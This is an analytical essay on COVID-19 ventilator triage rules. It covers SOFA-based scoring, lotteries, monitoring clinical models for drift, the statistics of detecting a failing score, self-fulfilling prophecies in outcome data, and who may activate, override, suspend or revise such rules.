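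Tolchin and colleagues suggest giving patients from deprived neighborhoods slightly higher priority, using an index based on home address. Oregon's weighted lottery does something similar to break ties. This compensates people for disadvantage, which is a value judgement, but doesn't make the score more accurate. A Black patient with kidney disease in a wealthy suburb would get no help. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others, so the adjustment might have done little about the racial gap there. Tolchin's team left the study of its effect to future research.

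Riviello and colleagues compared a lottery with the Massachusetts score in a simulated shortage among 244 patients who had been on ventilators. When only the top tier got a ventilator, 76 patients who had survived in reality died under the score, compared with 88 under the lottery, a difference that could be due to chance. In a milder shortage, the score had a clear advantage, with 8 such deaths compared with 23.

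In the severe shortage, the extra deaths under the score included 18 of the 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 of the 203 others (29%). But the lottery did not consistently reduce deaths among Black patients, or in any other racial group, across the levels of shortage the researchers tried. With only 41 Black patients, the simulation could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

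## Can a failing rule be detected while the crisis is under way?

In early 2020, many US hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Like a triage rule, the model applied a threshold chosen before the pandemic to patients who came during it, although it didn't allocate ventilators. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts week by week, with at most one per patient per day.

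| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Part of the jump from 9% to 21% came from the fall in patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which kept many healthier people away. With only the original 953 alerts, the share among the remaining 6,634 patients would still have risen to 14%. The additional alerts raised it from 14% to 21%.

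Those alerts may have been correct. Wong's team didn't measure the model's accuracy, and a working model should flag more patients when the average patient is sicker. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and many hospitals had planned their response for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

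Other models were steadier. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on records from two German hospitals. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic and AUROC did not change significantly, but the predicted risks of sepsis and delirium matched the observed rates less closely than before.

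### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Hospitals can monitor a rule's inputs, its outputs, or what happens to patients afterward. The sepsis study examined outputs. For a ventilator rule, the options would be as follows.

| Monitoring | Example | What it can detect | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ages, organ scores, missing blood tests | Different patients or different record-keeping | Days |
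| Outputs | Share of patients in each tier | A change in how many patients the rule favors or refuses | Days |
| Outcomes | Deaths at each score | Scores that no longer match or rank the risk of death | Weeks |

In the spring of 2020, input monitoring could have shown within days that most ventilated patients had failing lungs and little else wrong. Output monitoring could have shown that New York's rule would put most of them in the red tier and leave the choice among them to a lottery. Neither could have shown that age had become a better predictor than SOFA, because that requires knowing who died. If the same kinds of patients arrive with the same scores and more of them die, the rule's inputs and outputs don't change.

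Missing data can be an early sign that a rule is failing. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Their risk predictions tended to become less accurate when more of the expected measurements were missing or late, and these data problems appeared before or alongside the decline. Changes in patients' demographics had little connection with the loss of accuracy. This matters for SOFA because a busy hospital may treat a missing test as normal, which lowers the score. But the systems' accuracy declined over months, and the study covers only one organization.

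Some companies estimate a model's performance without waiting for outcomes, by assuming that its predicted risks are right. If the model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death, the method assumes that about 30 of them will die. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), such estimates are usually too high when the link between the inputs and the outcome changes. In triage, that change is what most needs detecting, and this method would fail to detect it.

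### False alarms

A drift detector compares recent cases with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried a detector that needed no outcome data on a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector found no shift when the team compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years. It did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, because the longer period had diluted a brief change. The team got the best results with 1,000 hospital stays per test, far more than a single intensive-care unit is likely to have in two weeks. They gave no false-alarm rate.

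Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing had changed. One of them, the population stability index (PSI), sorts a measurement such as age into ten bins. It then compares each bin's current share of cases, *a*, with its earlier share, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

The usual alarm level for the population stability index (PSI) is 0.2. With 50 new cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29 days, and with 200 on an average of 1.6 days. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of new cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases, almost enough for an alarm, and 0.045 for 200. Another detector, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised false alarms on an average of only 0.4 days at 50 cases a day.

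A test that raises fewer false alarms still needs many patients to detect changes reliably. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing medical AI after its approval, used a strict form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to tell apart groups of patients from two hospitals. The test raised no false alarms when both groups came from the same hospital, but it detected every change of hospital only when the groups had at least 500 patients.

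An alarm can be correct even when the predictions haven't become worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways and monitored two models that read them. A monitor of the models' internal features raised an alarm for 97% of the changes, and a monitor of their outputs did so for 52%. In six further tests, the team altered the features without changing the outputs. The predictions stayed the same, but the feature monitor raised an alarm every time. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports a similar result with real X-rays. A detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the model's AUROC stayed about the same.

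Knowing which inputs have changed may not identify the fault either. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US veterans' health system uses to find high-risk patients. Of the veterans flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, but rebuilding the score without them didn't reduce the decline. Hospitalization or death had also become about a fifth less common among all veterans, roughly the same proportional fall, so the score may have been finding high-risk patients about as well as before.

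A triage committee that gets an input or output alarm should check its patients' outcomes as soon as it can. It shouldn't take the alarm as proof that the rule has failed.

### How many outcomes are enough?

When few patients have completed their treatment, a bad score can look good by chance. Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (1982) gives a formula for this uncertainty. For an AUROC of *A*, with *D* patients who died and *S* who survived, the standard error is

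SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*D* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*S* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*D* × *S*)}

Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) estimates the chance that two patients who died both scored higher than one survivor, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) estimates the chance that one patient who died scored higher than two survivors.

Suppose SOFA's true AUROC is 0.59, as in Raschke's study, and 40% of patients die. Fifty completed cases would then include 20 deaths and 30 survivors. *Q*₁ is 0.418, *Q*₂ is 0.438 and the standard error is 0.083. A hospital that measured exactly 0.59 would get a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.75, which is 1.96 standard errors on each side. That interval includes 0.74, which the planners might have expected and which is about what SOFA achieved among Sherak's pre-pandemic intensive-care patients. The last column of the table also accounts for chance variation in the measured AUROC.

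| Completed cases | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.59 | Approximate chance of ruling out 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.43 to 0.75 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.47 to 0.71 | 73% |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.51 to 0.67 | 96% |

With 50 cases, the hospital can't tell whether the score works as well as promised or is worse than a lottery. With 200, it can usually reject the promised figure, but it can't tell whether the score is nearly useless or moderately helpful. Checking the score within one group of patients takes even longer. If Black patients make up a fifth of the 200 cases, the interval for them runs from about 0.41 to 0.77.

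A change in the overall death rate is easier to detect. According to MDCalc, about 21% of patients who score 4 to 7 die. If 20 of the first 50 such patients died, the 95% interval for their death rate would be 26% to 54%, which excludes 21%. The hospital would know that the score's predicted risks were wrong, but not whether the score still ranked patients correctly.

Hospitals can also update the evidence after each patient, using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. If the predicted risk of death is 20%, each death adds 0.8 to a running total and each survival subtracts 0.2, but the total never goes below zero. If the real risk has risen to 40%, the total grows by about 0.2 per patient. It then takes roughly 25 completed cases to reach an alarm level of 5, and about 50 to reach a level of 10. The lower level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested such charts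 on clinical risk models, recommends no standard level. Before setting one, a hospital should decide how many false alarms it will accept, based on how much harm a delay would do.

### Waiting for the outcomes

Some outcomes in Kopanitsa's study, such as whether a ward patient needed intensive care, came within 24 to 72 hours, while others took up to eight weeks. Outcomes for ventilated COVID-19 patients were among the slower ones, since half of the Bronx survivors stayed in the hospital for more than 29 days.

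Because deaths come sooner than recoveries, a hospital that counts only completed cases will overestimate the death rate at first. It can avoid this by counting all patients' deaths within a fixed period, such as the 28 days that Jezmir's team used, but then it has to wait four weeks for each patient. In the simulation by Walsh and colleagues, rationing in New York City lasted 15 days, so it would have ended before anyone put on a ventilator during it had reached day 28. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. A detector that received outcomes immediately detected a model's decline soon after it began, but when outcomes arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the roughly 33 days of the test.

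In normal times a hospital has time to detect a failing rule. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* that the AUROC of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 was 0.09 lower for patients from 2017 to 2019. Sherak's team found a drop about twice as large for SOFA between earlier intensive-care patients and those with COVID-19. A new disease can cause such a change in weeks.

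Combining records from many hospitals reaches 200 cases sooner, but it doesn't shorten the 28-day wait. It can also hide a local failure. SOFA seemed to rank patients in the wrong direction in St. Louis and the right direction in Chicago, and combined figures would have averaged the two.

### How the rule hides its own errors

Once rationing begins, the deaths of patients who were refused ventilators make the score look accurate. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 60% risk of death on a ventilator, and the hospital has only 50 ventilators. It refuses ventilators to the 50 patients with the highest scores, although the scores are unrelated to risk. All 50 of those patients die, compared with 30 of the 50 who get ventilators.

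The hospital now has records of 80 deaths and 20 survivors, which make 1,600 pairs. In 1,000 of them, the patient who died was in the high-scoring half and the survivor in the low-scoring half. In the other 600, both were in the low-scoring half, so the pair is a tie and counts as 0.5. The apparent AUROC is (1,000 + 300)/1,600, or 0.81, although the true value is 0.50.

The same calculation works for a score that contains some information or ranks patients backward. Throughout the next table, the average risk on a ventilator is 60%, and the hospital refuses the high scorers.

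| Score | Risk on a ventilator, low scorers | Risk on a ventilator, high scorers | True AUROC | Apparent AUROC | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Uninformative | 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 20 |
| Backward | 70% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 15 |

The backward score saves five fewer people than a lottery would, yet its apparent AUROC is 0.79, higher than almost any undistorted AUROC for SOFA in COVID-19 patients. The three scores' apparent AUROCs are also too close together for a hospital with a few hundred cases to tell the scores apart.

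Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, with scarce ventilators as one of their examples. They considered a hospital that used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. If the model's AUROC rises after this change, the refused patients must be doing worse than before. The proof assumes that patients fall into two groups and that the mix stays the same. A rising AUROC therefore can't count as evidence that the hospital chose the right patients, though it doesn't prove the choice was wrong either, because in a real shortage someone will do worse under any rule.

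Updating the score with the new records can make the error permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die. When the hospital retrains the model on these cases, the predicted survival falls to 0%, and the hospital doesn't notice any later improvement in ECMO.

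One response is to leave the refused patients out of the calculation. In the first example, this gives the correct AUROC of 0.50, because the scores of the 50 ventilated patients are unrelated to which of them died. But this can also make a good score look poor, because the ventilated patients' scores all fall within a narrow range.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. When doctors give extra treatment to patients whom a model marks as high-risk, the treatment may prevent the predicted event, so the team monitored only patients who didn't get the extra treatment. They showed that this approach can work if the treatment decision depends only on recorded information, or if any hidden bias in the choice of patients stays constant. But when simulated doctors followed a threshold almost without exception,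 and the highest-risk patients changed most, the alarm came much later because those patients were mostly missing from the data. New York's rule would create a similar gap, because patients who score above 11 don't get a ventilator while others are waiting.

### Learning about the patients the rule refuses

A hospital could decide some close cases by lottery. It could draw among patients who score 6 to 9, instead of always putting those who score 6 or 7 ahead of those who score 8 or 9, and then compare how the winners from each group do. On MDCalc's figures, 78.5% of the first group and 66.7% of the second would survive, so a lottery that chose equally from both would save about six fewer people per 100 ventilators than the rule. If those figures no longer hold, the lottery might save as many people as the rule.

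The comparison would also need more than 100 patients on ventilators from each group, probably from several hospitals. With 50 from each group, the margin of error for the difference in death rates would be about 17 percentage points, larger than the expected difference of 12. If high scorers have a known chance of winning a ventilator, such as one in four, researchers can count each winner as four patients when they calculate the AUROC. This doesn't work for patients who have no chance of winning one.

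New York's rule already calls for a lottery when there are too many red patients, so hospitals could learn from the results without changing anyone's priority. Comparing winners with losers would show how much a ventilator improves survival, which the simulations had to assume. Some losers would get a ventilator in a later draw, so the analysis would have to allow for that. The comparison would provide no information about the yellow and blue tiers.

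Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers use the model. This tests whether using the model saves lives, rather than whether its predictions look accurate. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years and may be unethical in some cases. To run one during a shortage that lasts weeks, researchers would at least need an approved plan before the shortage began.

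Silent scoring avoids the problem of refused patients. The hospital calculates everyone's score and tier before rationing starts but doesn't act on them, so the rule can't cause the deaths it predicts. Nurses in Boston collected scores this way in spring 2020. But silent scoring wouldn't have given New York much warning. The Bronx records begin on March 1, and rationing in the simulation began on March 31. By then, only patients from the first three days of March would have had a 28-day outcome. The hospital could have checked everyone else's inputs and tiers, but not whether the tiers predicted death.

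Hospitals that aren't rationing, like the 22 that Hermsen and colleagues studied, can record what happens to patients whom the rule would refuse elsewhere. A region that the disease reaches later could use such records from regions it reached earlier. But patients at a less crowded hospital may survive more often, and doctors there still choose whom to put on a ventilator.

Jezmir's 2,272 patients fell ill in the spring of 2020, and their 28-day outcomes existed by the summer, but the study appeared in 2021, too late to be used in the 2020 crisis. To use such records during a crisis, hospitals would need to agree beforehand on who collects them, who analyzes them each week and which result would trigger a review of the rule. Few hospitals have experience with this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI in medical use, found little direct evidence on how well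 monitoring works once a system is in use.

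## Who may override or suspend the rule, and do overrides help?

Evidence that a triage rule is failing helps patients only if someone has the authority to act on it. Officials activate a rule by declaring that it now applies to everyone. A triage team overrides it by departing from it for one patient, and a hospital or state suspends it by switching it off for all patients. Each decision depends on different facts, so one person is rarely best placed to make all three.

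| Decision | Sensible trigger | Who can best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A shortage that transfers and extra equipment can't cover | Officials who can see beds across the region |
| Override | A decisive fact about one patient that the rule lacks | The triage team, with a second reviewer |
| Suspension | Signs that the rule misjudges patients in general | Whoever monitors the results, with another method ready |

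A triage officer who knows a patient's history in detail may be able to tell that the patient's score is misleading, which a state official can't. But the official may know that a hospital fifty miles away has ten free ventilators when the officer does not.

### Rules that nobody activated

The fullest account of activation in the United States is ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a review of what each state did. Nine states declared crisis standards of care and 42 did not, counting the District of Columbia as a state. At least 39 of the 42 had crisis conditions at some point. The reviewers lacked the information to confirm crisis conditions in two states.

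Many of the nine declarations came at the start of the pandemic and included broad legal protections that conditions may not have justified, so the states that made them were not necessarily the worst hit. In 11 states, hospitals or a hospital association declared a crisis without the state, which seems to have achieved little beyond publicity. In 15 states, hospitals apparently gave crisis care with no official declaration or supporting state action, although some of those states were running overflow sites for patients.

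ASPR TRACIE gives several reasons for the missing declarations. Conditions moved back and forth between strained and critical, so officials struggled to say when the crisis had begun. Anecdotal evidence also suggests political pressure. Liability was another obstacle, because most states gave health workers no extra legal protection, and a doctor who followed a triage rule could have ended up in court. Some states that did offer protection limited it to treating COVID-19 patients, even though a patient with another disease might need the same ventilator.

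New York City's hospitals wrote guidelines, and some appointed triage committees. Dastidar, a physician in the city, reports in *Balancing COVID-19 Quantity and Quality of Care via Geographic Redistribution* that hospitals didn't use them because they lacked supporting legislation, though Walsh and colleagues mention one exception. Hospitals instead doubled or tripled their intensive-care beds, and doctors and nurses covered two to three times their usual number of patients. Dastidar wonders whether this led to worse outcomes for patients who could have survived. If so, the hospitals avoided rationing ventilators by giving each patient less staff attention, and no triage rule covered how to divide that attention.

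When nobody activates a triage rule, doctors may still ration care, as the Geneva figures on instructions against intensive care suggest, but nobody records who went without treatment or why.

In the Netherlands, triage guidelines take effect only when the health ministry declares a severe nationwide shortage of intensive-care beds, and hospitals must then follow them by law (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023, *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*). This settles who decides and gives doctors legal backing, but it does little for a single overwhelmed hospital while others still have room.

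### Switching a rule off

Three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had complained about them. Alerts there did rise around that time. Wong and colleagues argue that any hospital using such a system has a responsibility to be able to assess its alerts and disable them quickly. Their data can't show whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

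Complaints were probably a good enough reason to pause an alert, because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without it. Suspending a ventilator rule is more serious, because patients would still compete for ventilators and someone would have to choose among them that same day. The plan therefore needs to name a replacement in advance, such as a lottery or a triage team, and the person who suspends the rule needs some reason to think the replacement will do better.

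Some triggers for suspending a rule don't require waiting for deaths. A large US city stopped using its bail algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews it relied on. A hospital could similarly agree to suspend SOFA if more than a set share of its patients lacked the necessary blood tests.

Overriding a rule case by case is a poor substitute for suspending it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release for anyone. It now made many more recommendations to detain, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

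### Meehl's exceptional case

Meehl generally trusted formulas over clinicians, but he gave a famous example of when a clinician should ignore one. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but the clinician can be sure of it, and it makes the trip very unlikely.

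Few facts in intensive care are clear enough to show for certain that an override is right. Suppose Patients A and B need the same ventilator, and their scores imply survival chances of 67% and 80%. The rule favors B. The team then learns of a new complication and believes it cuts B's chance to 10%, so it chooses A. If the team is right, 100 such overrides save 57 more people than following the rule would. If it is wrong and B's chance is still 80%, they save 13 fewer. One justified override therefore makes up for about four mistaken ones. A team that sees a reason to override the rule in every tenth patient could easily do more harm than good.

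### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the program labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether the workers noticed.

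To a large extent, workers adjusted for mistaken scores. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled that way by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been sound, because more than half of the underestimated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

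De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. The workers heard the call themselves and could still open the original records, which had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The study can't separate these influences, and people hired later might do worse.

A careful person could also see the fault, because the program had the wrong data about a family and the right data was on another screen. But when a new virus makes age a better predictor than organ failure, a doctor who checks the patient's record will find nothing wrong, because every number in it is correct.

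### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a less encouraging result from 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the city that stopped using its bail algorithm in 2020. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges could overrule it for any reason. They overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

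A judge may overrule an algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. To measure skill separately, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Because the court assigned judges more or less at random, the researchers could also estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. On average, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the cases to overrule at random.

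The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for similar-looking defendants, but made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A doctor who has just lost a patient might react the same way to the next similar patient.

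Fear of blame can also affect whether people override a rule. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges then risked less by being lenient. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Triage officers who fear a lawsuit might likewise stick to a rule they no longer believe in.

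### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Recent medical studies mostly test diagnosis, where researchers can check the answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, published in October 2026, covers 1,300 assessments of ear images. In 499, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians were right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they switched to the AI's answer and 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors of ear medicine rejected it most often, and were right in 11 of those 26 cases.

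*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar problem with images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and made the wrong diagnosis.

Doctors can also trust an AI too much. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). But physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 40% of comparable consultations, and the difference could be due to chance.

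### Why the results differ

Whether an override helps depends partly on what the person knows. The child-welfare workers had a phone call and a set of records that the program had misread, whereas the ear specialists were looking at the same image as the AI. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and most made poor use of the extra facts in it.

The accuracy of the rule matters just as much. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of a rule's wrong recommendations and 10% of its correct ones. Suppose also that there are only two options, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

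| Errors by the rule alone | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Overrides that are right | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 115 |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 160 |
| 400 | 240 | 60 | 80% | 220 |

The same reviewer more than doubles the errors of a very good rule and nearly halves those of a bad one. Overrides start to help once the rule is wrong in more than one case in seven. Studies of an AI working under the conditions it was built for will therefore tend to make overrides look bad, and they are little guide to what would happen after conditions change. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer stays equally skilled after the change, and a doctor facing a new disease may not.

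### Different teams, different patients

Overrides can also reduce the consistency that made a fixed rule attractive. Triage exercises show that much of it can be lost even when everyone is trying to follow the same document.

In the Ontario exercise by Christian and colleagues, two officers independently applied the protocol to each patient, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers hoped to need the third officer in fewer than 5% of cases, but disagreements required one in 54.9% of cases. Agreement on admission was good, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.74 at the two hospitals (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). At the 120-hour check, when few patients remained, the kappas were 0.42 and 0. Most disputes involved one pair of officers, and the third officer sided with the same member of that pair 95.7% of the time. Three of the four officers had helped to write the protocol, but they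 had only an hour's training in applying it.

Abma and colleagues asked eight Dutch triage teams to rank fictitious patients, with four teams ranking each set. The teams mostly agreed, but they disagreed about a 22-year-old woman who had taken an overdose. Two teams gave her the first bed, one put her sixth, and one refused her on grounds that weren't in the guidelines. Two teams also lowered the priority of a man with Down syndrome because they expected him to need the ventilator for longer.

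Some of the departures would have looked like compliance in the file. The Dutch guidelines let a team prefer the patient with the better prognosis only if the chances of survival differ by more than 20%. Some participants thought it acceptable to let other considerations, such as a long rehabilitation, decide whether a difference was that large. One intensive-care doctor explained that "by carefully considering the story you turn it into 20%."

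*Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) reports similar accounts from members of triage teams in Washington State. Factors such as pregnancy sometimes moved a patient into a higher or lower category, and several participants chose the more hopeful category when they were unsure. Ethicists on the teams helped by pointing out how the team had treated similar patients earlier.

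Formal overrides may add little to disagreement among triage staff. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (2026) tested an ambulance triage scale that lets staff raise a patient's urgency by hand. Agreement was 0.602 with these changes and 0.621 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement. The staff disagreed mainly about how to apply the triage scale.

### When oversight protects the rule

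Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that the power to override can do harm even when nobody uses it. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. The promise of a human check makes a flawed tool look legitimate without correcting its errors. In an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green points out that reviewers often have many cases and little time. Reviewers in a hospital during a surge would have even less time. A state could keep a SOFA cut-off that had stopped working and answer every critic by saying that doctors may depart from it.

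Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public is asked to accept either.

Green acknowledges Allegheny County as an exception. If the program there had decided alone, its faulty scores would have determined which families got a visit. The best bail judges also show that some people can improve on an algorithm. Both examples support Green's demand for evidence, because the same power to override produced good results in Allegheny County and mostly bad ones in the bail courts. A hospital could test its triage team by including wrong scores in an exercise and counting how many the team caught and how many correct scores it rejected.

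### What an override record must hold

To find out whether its overrides are saving lives, a hospital needs to record the reason for each one, and whether the team knew a fact that the rule didn't include or just disagreed with the rule's priorities. It can't tell from the number of overrides, because the good and bad judges overrode equally often. To prevent the kind of adjustment the Dutch doctor described, the team should write down its estimate of each patient's chances before anyone checks which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

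The record should also hold the information the team used, along with the data that went into the score and the rule's recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because they were able to compare the scores workers saw with those the program should have shown.

A second reviewer should judge the case without knowing the first reviewer's answer, as Ontario's arbitrator did. The hospital should keep both answers, even when they agree. Keeping both made it possible to trace most of the disputes in the Ontario exercise to one pair of officers.

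Finally, the hospital needs to know the outcomes for the patient who gained the ventilator and the one who lost it. These outcomes alone won't show whether the override was right, since the patient who lost the ventilator might have died even with it. The bail study addressed a similar problem by using the random assignment of judges, and hospitals could assign triage teams by a rota unrelated to the patients. Hospitals would also have to pool their records, because even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers couldn't reliably tell how well any individual judge had done.

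A record of the reasons for overrides can be useful much sooner. If 30 of a month's 40 overrides concern old kidney damage, it is no longer an exceptional case. The fault is in the score, and overrides will correct it only for patients whose triage team happens to notice.

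## How can a rule be revised without losing the benefits of fixing it?

When override records or patients' outcomes point to a fault in the rule itself, someone has to be able to change it, or hospitals will repeat the same mistake until the crisis ends. But a rule that a hospital can change whenever it likes no longer binds anyone. Suppose a hospital refuses ventilators to patients who score above 7, and on Monday it turns away a patient who scores 8. On Tuesday a board member's brother arrives, also scoring 8, and the hospital raises the cut-off to 8. The change may have a sound medical reason, but the first patient's family has no way of knowing whether it does.

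The usual answer is to decide before the crisis how the rule can be changed. The plan then states who may change which part, on what evidence and with how much notice, and what happens to patients already judged under the old version. Officials still bind themselves in Elster's sense, but to a revision procedure rather than a permanent rule.

Authority could depend on whether a change concerns a prediction or a value. The table shows one possible division.

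| Part of the rule | Example | Who could change it | Basis | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How to score a missing blood test | Technical panel | Hospital records | One day |
| Prediction | Length of a time trial | Technical panel | Patients' outcomes | One day |
| Threshold | The cut-off at 11 | State health officials, advised by the panel | Outcomes and the size of the shortage | Several days |
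| Values | Priority for health workers | State health officials, after public comment | Published reasons | Several weeks |

### Appeals against a decision and challenges to the rule

The philosopher Norman Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued that it is easier to set up a fair process for rationing health care than to agree on principles for rationing it. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for such a process. The institution must publish its decisions and reasons, and fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. People must have a way to challenge decisions and get them revised. Someone must enforce the other three conditions. *SARS and hospital priority setting* applied the conditions to a hospital's decisions during the SARS outbreak.

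The condition on revision and appeal covers both a family's claim that a hospital applied the rule wrongly to one patient and anyone's claim that the rule itself is wrong. Massachusetts's 2020 guidance let families appeal against a miscalculated score or the loss of a ventilator, but not against the allocation framework itself. That restriction makes sense in an emergency, because three committee members at one hospital shouldn't rewrite state policy while other patients wait. But challenges to the rule then need a separate route, with someone obliged to answer them.

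Daniels's conditions don't specify how much evidence a revision needs or how quickly it must be made. A committee could publish its reasons, hear every objection and still keep using a score that ranks patients badly.

### Changes after civil-rights complaints

Some of the best-documented revisions of 2020 began with complaints, long before there was good data on how the rules performed. On March 28, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a bulletin on discrimination in triage. Piscitello and colleagues noted that several states then changed their protocols over concerns about disability and age.

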